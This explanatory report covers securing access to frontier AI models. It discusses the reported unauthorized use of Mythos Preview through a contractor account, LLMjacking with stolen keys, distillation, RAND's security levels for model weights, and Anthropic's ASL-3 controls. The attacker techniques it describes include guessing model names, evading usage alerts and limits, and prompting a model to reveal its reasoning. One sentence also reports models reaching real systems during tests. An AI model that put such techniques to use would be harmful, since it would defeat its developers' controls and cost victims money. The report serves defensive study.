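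Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes further passages from the report. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members hunt for information about unreleased models. One member had worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use models and software for that purpose. The group guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It also claimed to have access to many other unreleased Anthropic models.

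Nearly all of this comes from one unnamed person, who appears to have been the contractor. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reports that a member of the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are fairly good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how it got in. The person also said that, to avoid detection, the group had tried only harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. A person who fears reprisal has an obvious reason to say this, and only Anthropic's logs could confirm it.

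Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). It said it had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems. These statements don't confirm the access or the guessed location. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks after it first got in.

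Some later accounts are more definite than the passages Slashdot quotes. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a security consultant blames "shared credentials", but those passages don't show whether the other members used the contractor's login or only sent requests through the contractor.

All these reports describe use of the model, and none describes anyone copying its weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the account.

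### Where authentication ends

If the contractor had logged in with a hardware security key on an approved laptop, the system would have been right to accept the login, because the contractor was a real user with a real account. A valid login establishes who somebody is, but access is rightful only if the developer has also authorized that person to use that model. The failure was apparently in authorization.

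If the report is right, the main obstacle to reaching Mythos Preview from the contractor's account was not knowing where to find it. A request to an AI service has to specify a model by name or address. Developers tend to build these names from a pattern, such as the product, the version and a date, which makes them easy to guess. If a pattern leaves ten plausible names and 60 plausible dates, there are 600 possibilities, or about 9 bits of entropy, compared with more than 52 bits for a random password of only eight characters.

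A long random address would be a poor access control, even though it would be practically impossible to guess. Everyone who uses the model needs the address, so copies would end up in settings files, logs and messages at dozens of organizations. It would work like a shared password, and the developer couldn't revoke one person's access without changing the address for everybody.

A service can instead check each request for each model:

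1. It identifies the person or program from the credential that came with the request.
2. It reads which model the request asks for.
3. It looks for a current permission that allows this identity to use this model.
4. If it finds none, it refuses, with the same reply it gives for a model that doesn't exist.

Under this rule, nobody can use a new model until they are granted access. A correct guess doesn't provide access, and the reply doesn't reveal that the guess was correct. Refusals can also help detect misuse, since a dozen requests for nonexistent models from an evaluator's account in one afternoon is a reason to call the evaluator.

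Anthropic has not published the details needed to tell whether such a check would have refused the group. If the contractor's account had a general permission for unreleased models, requiring a separate permission for each model would have kept it out of Mythos Preview. But the contractor's company may have been an approved tester. If all its staff reached Anthropic under one company identity, the requests would have looked legitimate. The check would then have worked only if each person had a separate identity, or if the company enforced the same rule inside its own environment. The group's claim that it could use many other unreleased models fits the first explanation slightly better.

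### Mercor and what suppliers know

According to Bloomberg's source, the details of Anthropic's naming format came from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their models. The Tom's Hardware article *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the criminal group Lapsus$ used the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The data included profiles and personal information of people Mercor had recruited. Several class action lawsuits followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

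If this account is correct, the Discord group first used Mythos Preview only 14 days after the malicious LiteLLM releases. No victim in that sequence could have fully protected itself by securing only its own logins.

The group may not have needed the Mercor data, though. The names of released models are public, because customers have to put them in their requests, and the group already used bots to search GitHub and other sites for details. Nothing in the public accounts shows that Mercor was the vendor in Anthropic's statement, and Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that gave the contractor access.

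Suppliers often learn sensitive things in their work. A company that rates a model's answers may learn the model's name, what it is meant to be good at and roughly when it will launch. An evaluation company also needs working accounts, sometimes for models with their safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three later incidents, in which the company's models got into real computer systems during tests, to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. Anthropic depended on a supplier's security there in much the same way, although nobody had misused a supplier's account.

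Even if a developer cancels a supplier's keys after a breach, outsiders still know what they have read. Developers are safer if they assume that model names and addresses will leak, and make sure that knowing them doesn't let anyone use a model without permission.

### Hijacked model accounts

The Discord group apparently wanted to try a new model. Many criminals just want to run models without paying for them, a practice that the security company Sysdig named LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on incidents that its Mandiant teams investigated that year. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

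Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* describes "multiple incidents" at organizations that had called in specialists. Google's investigators saw charges of over $100,000 a day at some of these victims. Those are the worst figures from the incidents, so they show how expensive a hijacking can be, but not how often it happens or what a typical one costs.

The attackers looked for model services that companies had left open to the internet, or for valid API keys. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), they most often started with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key, GitHub token or active session token. One group took keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off alerts. Another ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in data containing an active token,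 which let the group bypass both the password and the second factor.

In several cases, the victim had not been using its cloud provider's AI services until the intruders switched them on. A company can therefore receive a very large bill for AI even if it has no AI product and no AI keys to leak, and it may have no alerts for a service it doesn't use.

In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. If those requests account for the whole bill, each cost roughly $2. At that price, the requests must have been long, more like those an AI agent makes than short questions to a chatbot.

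A service used the keys to resell stolen access for about $60 a month. It would need almost 17,000 subscribers to take in $1 million in a month, so the criminals probably earned far less than the victim lost.

CyberInsider reports that Sysdig already saw attackers using stolen cloud credentials to enable models in 2024, and estimated that this could cost over $100,000 a day. The resale market, in which one group breaks in and another sells the access, seems to have grown since then.

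### What stolen access can and cannot give

A hijacked account lets criminals run a capable model under someone else's name and at someone else's expense. If the provider notices the misuse, it will first trace it to the account's owner. Tom's Hardware describes an underground toolkit that was advertised as a custom AI for cyberattacks but sent its requests to commercial models such as Gemini. Tools like this need many requests, so companies with large usage allowances are attractive targets.

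Mythos Preview was restricted in April, and outsiders could not buy access at any price. An attacker with the contractor's account would therefore have gained abilities that most defenders didn't have.

This access doesn't let the attacker alter the model, and it ends when the provider cancels the account. But the attacker keeps the answers and can use them for distillation. Google Cloud calls the original model the "teacher" and the one trained on its answers the "student". In simple notation, if the teacher answers question *xᵢ* with *yᵢ*, training adjusts the student's weights θ to increase

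Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; θ),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives the same answer. Companies often distil models legitimately, but Google forbids it for Gemini without permission.

The student imitates the teacher's behaviour in the fields that the questions cover. It doesn't contain the teacher's weights, and the attacker still needs a base model and computing power to train it. The student also learns less if the answers omit the teacher's reasoning, which providers often show only in summary. In early 2026, Google Cloud reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its reasoning in full. At its average rate, the hijacked account that made 500,000 requests in eight hours could have sent 100,000 prompts in about an hour and a half.

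Distillation might also cost too little to stand out on a bill. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* puts the price of Mythos at $125 per million output tokens. At that price, 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $25,000, which a large company might easily spend on normal work. There is no sign that the Discord group tried this, and a few people building simple websites would collect far too few answers for distillation. Resellers could collect many more, because their customers' prompts and the model's answers pass through the resellers' servers.

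### Which controls would have helped

The two kinds of misuse call for somewhat different defences. The table assumes that Bloomberg's account of the Mythos case is correct.

| Control | Contractor's account | Hijacked company account |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each supplier employee | Shows who sent each request | Lets the company close one account without stopping the others |
| Permission for each model | Would probably have refused the request | Restricts the thief to models the account already covers |
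| Expiry at the end of the contract | No effect while the contract runs | Removes forgotten accounts before anyone steals them |
| Managed devices only | Makes sharing slower and riskier | Blocks many stolen staff logins, but not keys held by programs |
| Usage limits | Little effect on light use | Caps the loss |
| Alerts for unusual use | Hard to trigger with ordinary prompts | Easy to trigger with a sudden spike |

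Per-model permission is the most valuable of these for a restricted model, but it requires separate identities. Without them, the developer can only decide which models a whole supplier may use.

An account expiry date would probably not have helped here, since VKTR describes the contractor as a current employee. Expiry dates are still worth having, because almost a third of the employees in Keeper's 2021 survey had logged in to an account at a former employer. The developer should set each account to close automatically on the contract's end date, because a supplier has little reason to report departures promptly.

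Managed devices help less against an account holder who willingly shares access than against a thief. A contractor who wants to show a model to friends can share a screen or type in their questions. Having to go through the contractor limits how much the friends can do, which helps against distillation, but it doesn't fully prevent unauthorized use.

Spending limits are very effective against resale. At the rate of spending in the $1 million case, a daily limit of $5,000 would have cut the attacker off in under three minutes. It would also have stopped the company's own software until someone raised the limit, so a business that depends on AI can't set the limit too low.

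A usage limit has to cover the whole organization. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around limits on how fast each account could send requests. An identity that runs models should therefore not have permission to create accounts, raise limits or switch on new services. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google's researchers advise companies to treat any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a critical incident and to restrict each key to particular models.

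Alerts based on the content of requests would have been unlikely to catch the Discord group. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced automated monitoring for misuse by enterprise customers that works without retaining their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Such monitoring may well detect someone planning an attack, but a request for a simple website looks innocent no matter who sends it. Better warning signs would be an evaluator using a model outside their assignment, or one account sending requests from several homes at once.

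### The cost in delay

Tighter permissions slow down legitimate users. Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organizations in 15 countries by late May, according to IBTimes UK. If each organization had ten users and Anthropic spent five minutes reviewing each user, the reviews would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Several reviewers could share the work, but checking that someone in another country works for a partner may take days.

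Such delays can do harm. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws between April and late May, according to an Anthropic figure cited by IBTimes UK. That is roughly 1,400 a week, so starting a week later would have left many flaws unfixed for another week. Evaluators have even less time if a developer gives them a model a few days before launch. If a permission expires halfway through a test, they can lose the whole run.

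Tech Brew (2026) points out in its headline that the Discord group had Mythos before CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. The comparison is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that access checks delayed CISA's access, since deciding which institutions to include is separate from checking their logins.

A developer can do the slow work of verifying regular evaluators and issuing their security keys before a model is ready, then add a permission for the new model in minutes. It can also let each partner name its own users, up to a fixed number. This is faster, but it relies on the partner to choose users carefully and remove them on time. That is reasonable for a model that will soon be public, but for one as restricted as Mythos Preview, the developer should approve each user itself and keep someone on duty to handle urgent requests.

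## Authentication for access to the weights: RAND's five security levels

A developer can stop someone from using a model by closing their account, but that doesn't bring back copied weights, so the developer has to be stricter about who can read the weights than about who can use the model. RAND lists detailed measures for controlling access to the weights at each of its five security levels, and passwords are a small part of them. At the higher levels, much of the effort goes into limiting what people can do after they have logged in correctly.

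### What each level adds

The table shows the main measures that each level adds to control who can reach the weights and what they can take away.

| Level and attacker | Login | Permission | Weights and their keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1, amateurs | Password plus a text or app code | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of who opened the weights | Encryption of at least 128 bits, on a best-effort basis |
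| SL2, professional opportunists | Security key for every sensitive interaction, or again after about 60 seconds | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Encryption of at least 256 bits, keys in a key management system, weights only on servers |
| SL3, crime syndicates and insiders | As SL2 | Maximum numbers of people, permissions that need renewing, two approvers for changes to sensitive code | A few central storage sites, and interfaces that make copying difficult |
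| SL4, standard operations of leading state agencies | Random passwords and keys of at least 128 bits, on verified devices | A wait of about 24 hours before changes to the interface code take effect | Confidential computing and a hardware limit on output |
| SL5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | As SL4 | Nobody works with the system alone | An isolated network or sealed devices, and no way to recover lost keys |

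The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top levels ranged from the view that SL3's measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

SL2 replaces codes, which a fake login page can relay, with security keys. The keys must protect every "sensitive interaction", which includes reading the weights, changing any code that can read them, and changing any settings that affect security. If the keys protected only reading, an attacker without access to the weights could edit the list of people who have it.

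With a session of only 60 seconds, a stolen session token would work for another 30 seconds on average, but someone who worked with the weights for eight hours might have to touch their key up to 480 times. A training job can't touch a key, so people need to approve the code it runs instead.

Unlike SL2, SL3 aims to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Measures that restrict an insider also restrict an outsider who has stolen an insider's login, so SL3 is useful even to a company that trusts all its staff.

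### One request, from laptop to decryption key

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new model answers certain questions strangely, and needs to run her own analysis code on its weights. A system that combines measures from several levels might handle her request like this:

1. **Person.** She signs in with her security key.
2. **Device.** The access system checks that her laptop belongs to the company, is up to date and runs only approved software.
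3. **Purpose.** She states which model she needs, why and for how long. The system checks that her role permits this.
4. **Second approver.** A colleague reads the request and approves it with his own security key, on his own laptop.
5. **Machine.** The server that will run her code proves which software it is running.
6. **Decryption key.** A key service sends that server the key that unlocks the weights.
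7. **Log entry.** The system records who asked, who approved, which server received the key and when the permission ends.

Her laptop never receives the weights or the decryption key. A thief who stole it would still need her security key, a colleague's approval and a way to get the weights off the server.

The decryption key is necessary because the company uses encryption at rest, which means it stores the weights in scrambled form. A thief who copies the storage gets a terabyte of unreadable data. Guessing a random 256-bit key is infeasible, so the thief has to steal it. The key is only 32 bytes long, which makes it easier to lock away than the weights but also much easier to smuggle out. RAND notes that attackers may be able to recover a key from a computer's electrical or acoustic emissions, a method that many experts consider far too slow for stealing the weights themselves.

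A key management system keeps encryption keys in one guarded service, so nobody has to store them in code or settings files. It checks and logs each request for a key. This gives the company a second barrier, because an attacker who bypasses the storage permissions gets only the encrypted file.

The log must also survive an attacker with administrator rights. At SL2, users can add entries but not change them. At SL4, the log goes to a separate network through a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction.

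### How a server proves what it is running

The proof in step 5 is called remote attestation. A chip in the server holds a private key that the manufacturer can vouch for. As the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. The key service sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns

*q* = Sign(chip's private key; random number, hash of the software, *P*),

where *P* is a public key whose private half exists only in the server's protected memory. The key service checks the signature, the random number and whether the hash is on its list of approved software. It then encrypts the decryption key with *P*, so that only this server can read it. If an attacker has changed a single line of the software, the hash no longer matches and the server receives nothing.

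Attestation resembles a login with a security key, except that the signature covers the software instead of a website's address. It shows which software started, but approved software can still leak secrets if it has a bug, as Hugging Face's dataset workers did. Anyone who can edit the list of approved hashes can also approve malicious software, so the list needs as much protection as the weights.

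Encryption at rest stops protecting the weights once the server decrypts them for use. An administrator of the machine could then normally copy them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer whose memory the hardware shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights. The SL4 benchmark sets three conditions:

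- The trusted environment must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the environment and never leave it.
- The environment may run only specified, audited and signed code, and this code may output only the model's answers.

Step 6 above would break the rule about the key, because a central service sends the key to the server. Following the rule is safer, but the company would presumably have to encrypt the weights separately for each environment. The rule about code would also stop the researcher from running her own analysis there. She would have to work in an isolated network instead, or ask for an audit each time she changed her code.

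In mid-2024, RAND considered that confidential computing on GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculations) was too immature for production use. The versions available then did not protect against physical attacks. A developer buying chips today should check how far each point still applies.

### What a second approver adds

RAND requires multiparty authorization from SL3 upward. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Making a full copy of the weights, for example for a new data centre, requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive. Other sensitive actions require a review by security staff, which may cause a significant delay.

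Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule that covers every request to access weights. The employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people have access and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of their account to an attacker. The chance that at least one account is taken over in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, while the chance for at least two is only 1.7 percent. With 100 people, the figures are 63 and 26 percent, so requiring a second approver helps much less if a large group can approve each other's requests. The real benefit is also smaller than these figures suggest, because an attacker with one account can use it to trick the owner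 of another.

The 24-hour wait at SL4 defends against attackers who hold two people's credentials, as the attackers of LiteLLM did in October. If an attacker controls several employees' computers overnight, the wait gives other people time to notice the attacker's change and block it. The wait works for code changes, but a researcher can't wait a day every time she needs to examine a model.

Approvers also need time to read what they approve. If 50 people each make four requests a day, reviewing all 200 at two minutes each takes their colleagues almost seven hours in total, and some approvers will start approving requests without reading them. Permissions that last longer would reduce the number of requests, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen session. It is probably better to require a second approver only for direct access to the weights, and to build safer tools for routine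 work.

### How many people need access?

One of the main disagreements among the experts was over how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people, perhaps in the low tens, have access. Others considered cutting access that far unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The SL3 benchmark limits how many people may have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system restricts how much data they can take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly in an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. These round numbers are evidently a compromise, but it makes sense to treat copying more strictly than analysis.

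RAND suggests three ways to let people work with weights without being able to copy them:

- Staff use a fixed set of functions that the security team has checked.
- Staff run any code they like, but the system limits the total output.
- Staff work without restrictions on computers that have no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

Safe functions are hard to design. If a function returns any single weight on request, a program can collect them all by calling it repeatedly. Letting researchers choose any loss function (the formula that scores a model's output during training) is also dangerous, because they could choose one whose results reveal the weights.

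The three options would disrupt existing research. RAND acknowledges that many current workflows satisfy none of the options because they give people full access to the weights. These workflows include popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. A developer would have to rebuild these tools or move the researchers into the isolated room.

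The case for limiting access to a few people is strongest for permission to copy the weights or change the access rules, since few jobs require either. It is weaker for researchers who can reach the weights only through a well-tested interface. Excluding these researchers would slow research, including safety research, and would reduce the risk of theft much less than limiting who can copy the weights or change the rules.

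### Do limits on output work?

Experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave a system that holds the weights. Some thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic partly supports both views.

At SL3, RAND suggests limiting the total output of its second option to, for example, less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests that each researcher could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. These suggestions contradict each other, because 50 quotas of that size add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the model. To stay within 1 percent, each researcher could take out only about 17 megabytes a month.

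Seventeen megabytes is plenty for text and charts, but not for raw data from inside the model. If one snapshot of that data contains 10,000 values of two bytes each, 17 megabytes is enough for about 850 snapshots, so researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside the protected system and take out only the results.

A thief may also need much less than the full file. Models often still work well with each weight stored in only four bits, and part of a model may be useful on its own. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which is 100 gigabytes in this example. If each account has a quota of one gigabyte a month, a thief with one researcher's login would need more than eight years to take that much, while a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.

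The SL4 limit applies to all of a protected system's network connections combined, and hardware such as low-bandwidth cables enforces it. At the suggested 5 percent a year, a thief would need two years to take 100 gigabytes from one system. The main advantage is that no login can override the limit, even one with the highest administrator rights.

But a limit of 5 percent of a terabyte per year allows only about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens at four bytes per token. A single busy server can produce more than that. A developer with many customers would need a looser limit or many separately protected copies of the model, each of which would be another target. The limit is much easier to accept for an unreleased model that only a few people use.

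Output limits also depend on models being large. Under a quota of one gigabyte a month, a thief could steal a ten-gigabyte model in ten months. RAND says the approach may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits on the rate of outgoing data by May 2025. It expected to lower them over time until an intruder would find it very hard to steal the weights before being detected. To set up the limits, the company had to learn how data leaves its systems, which had already helped it detect attacks. This is modest evidence that a large developer can operate under such limits. Anthropic did not publish the rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

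### Emergency access and lost keys

All these controls can lock out the people who need to repair the system, so companies tend to keep the emergency "break glass" accounts that worried RAND's experts. Similar workarounds exist for staff who have lost a security key and for administrators who need to get into another person's account. Code systems that require two approvers also commonly have an override for urgent changes.

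At SL3, RAND requires that nobody be able to bypass the two-person rule for security-related code, whether through a built-in override or by editing the files directly. At SL5, it also forbids every means of recovering a lost key to the weights, so losing the key means losing the data permanently.

This closes the emergency route completely, but losing the key could mean losing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A developer could keep several protected copies, each with its own key, but would have to guard all of them.

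Below SL5, a company can split a recovery key among several people. In a method called Shamir's secret sharing, the company hides the key *s* in a random curve such as

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

and gives each of five people one point on it. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key. With suitable arithmetic, two points reveal nothing about it.

Suppose a single unsplit key, or each share of a split one, has an independent 5 percent chance per year of being lost and the same chance of being stolen. If the company kept two full copies of the key, the chance of losing both would fall to 0.25 percent, but the chance of at least one being stolen would rise to almost 10 percent. If it instead split the key into five shares, any three of which could recover it, both risks would be about 0.12 percent. Splitting therefore protects against both loss and theft, provided that the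 holders don't keep their shares in the same safe or on the same service.

A split key would still break the SL5 rule, because three holders could be tricked or forced into cooperating. For most developers, though, it seems better than an unrecoverable key, as long as using it immediately alerts several other people.

Companies can also block emergency accounts from requesting the key that decrypts the weights, so that a thief who takes over one of these accounts can't request it either. An engineer restarting a crashed server doesn't need the key, and neither does a legal department retrieving emails. SL5 also restricts how staff make repairs. They may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a serious fault while the service is down.

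### What Anthropic says it does

In 2024, RAND observed that developers' safety policies often named the attackers to defend against but did not yet contain concrete security plans. Anthropic's 2025 report filled some of this gap by describing protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which the company activated as a precaution when it released the model Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs from RAND's SL3, especially on insiders. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to systems that process weights. People who have that access, or can request it, count as "sophisticated" insiders and are out of scope, as are state groups that target the company specifically. The second approver should still make it harder for one of these insiders to steal weights alone. SL3 covers disgruntled employees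 in general and limits the number of people with authorized access.

At RAND's SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights. Anthropic, by contrast, lets partners host its models but requires them to have equivalent controls, including multifactor authentication, limited roles and approval for access to deployed models. Customers and regulators therefore have to trust the partner's controls as well as Anthropic's.

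In other respects, Anthropic's security is close to SL3. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent that SL3 calls for. It also uses honeypots, decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. SL3 also includes honeypots, although many of the experts doubted that they work.

### Stated controls and audited ones

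These descriptions come from Anthropic itself. It says ASL-3 involves more than 100 security controls, but that number doesn't measure how well any of them works. Outside auditors have examined part of the programme for several security certifications the company holds, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. Anthropic says third parties also reviewed its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements.

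A review of a design doesn't show that the finished system follows it, and the certifications don't correspond to RAND's levels. Anthropic's plans for further work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some exceptions existed in May 2025. Any company with so many controls probably has some, but an auditor should look at them first, because a rule that requires two approvers offers little protection if someone can easily bypass it.

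Outsiders would learn more from practical tests than from a list of controls. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an outside team of skilled attackers real employee credentials to see how far they get. At SL4, it recommends running software inside the protected system that continually tries to send data out. One expert said that such tests on classified networks that should have had no internet connection detected unintended communication about 300 times a year.

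Anthropic's policy has changed since the 2025 report. According to Anthropic, earlier versions said that if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, stricter safeguards should follow, including some against the theft of weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's goals, and rules for Risk Reports and their external review. In the first Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its models' catastrophic risks, considering both the models' abilities and the company's protective measures.

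GovAI, a research organization, describes one justification for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can always produce a safety case it finds convincing if enough depends on it. He was writing about model releases, but the objection applies equally to a company judging its own security.

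External review could partly answer it. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, has been able to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives people outside management a say in who checks the company's claims.

The public can't do this checking itself, because some details have to stay secret. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some passages, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version, which is a large group if the passages would help an attacker. RAND also recommends keeping important details of the security system confidential at SL4. Reviewers with full access could still publish useful facts, such as how many people can reach the weights and whether a test request without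 a second approver was blocked.

### Why know-how is harder to confine

Even perfect control over the weights would not protect the methods used to produce them. The RAND report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. That is almost a threefold gain in efficiency each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), so a competitor who steals several years of improvements could save a great deal of computing power.

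Output limits don't protect training methods, because a five-kilobyte description of a new method would pass through the 1.6-kilobyte-a-second connection from the SL4 example in about three seconds. Encryption and approvals help only while the method stays in a protected file and people don't discuss it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted rated many human routes, such as careless conversations and conference talks, as highly feasible even for amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method. Logins can support this if each project has its own permissions for code, documents and chat channels.

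These measures become burdensome sooner than those for weights. The first two levels are mostly good general practice, and the third adds formal data classification, separated networks and a programme against insider threats. The top two may involve shielded facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A developer could require a second person to approve access to its weights without most of its staff noticing, but it could hardly require such approval for every technical conversation.

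The insight levels build on the weight levels, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A developer can choose a different level for each. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.
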